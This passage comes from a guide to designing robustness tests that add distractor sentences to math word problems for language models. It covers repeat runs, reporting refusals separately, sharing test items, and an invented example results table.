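5. **Write several variants of each change.** They should differ in wording, position and any numbers they contain, so that the result does not depend on one peculiar sentence. Because variants of one problem are not independent, the tester should average the results for each problem before calculating the uncertainty.

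6. **Run the clean version twice.** Some answers change between identical runs, and the paired test needs this baseline.

7. **Report every version separately.** The report should give the clean and altered scores, the number of answers that changed in each direction, and the number of refusals and unreadable answers. A single combined score would hide whether a model was misled, refused to answer or was weak from the start.

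The tester should also let other researchers inspect the items, which Apple has not done with GSM-NoOp. If publishing the items would let them enter the training data of future models, the tester could publish a sample and let independent reviewers examine the full set privately.

In an invented test of 200 problems with one distractor each, the results might look like this:

| Version | Correct | Refused | Accuracy |
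|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 180 | 0 | 90% |
| Clean, second run | 179 | 0 | 89.5% |
| Neutral filler | 176 | 0 | 88% |
| Distractor | 150 | 10 | 75% |

The model's score fell 15 points from the clean version to the distractor version. It also fell 2 points with neutral filler, so about 13 points are due to something about the distractor other than its length. Ten problems ended in refusals, which account for up to 5 of those 13 points, depending on how many the model would otherwise have solved. Wrong answers account for the other 8 points or more. If people who received the same two versions scored 92% and 91%, ambiguity would be unlikely to explain most of the model's errors. If their score also fell to 75%, the tester should examine the items again before drawing any conclusion about the model.
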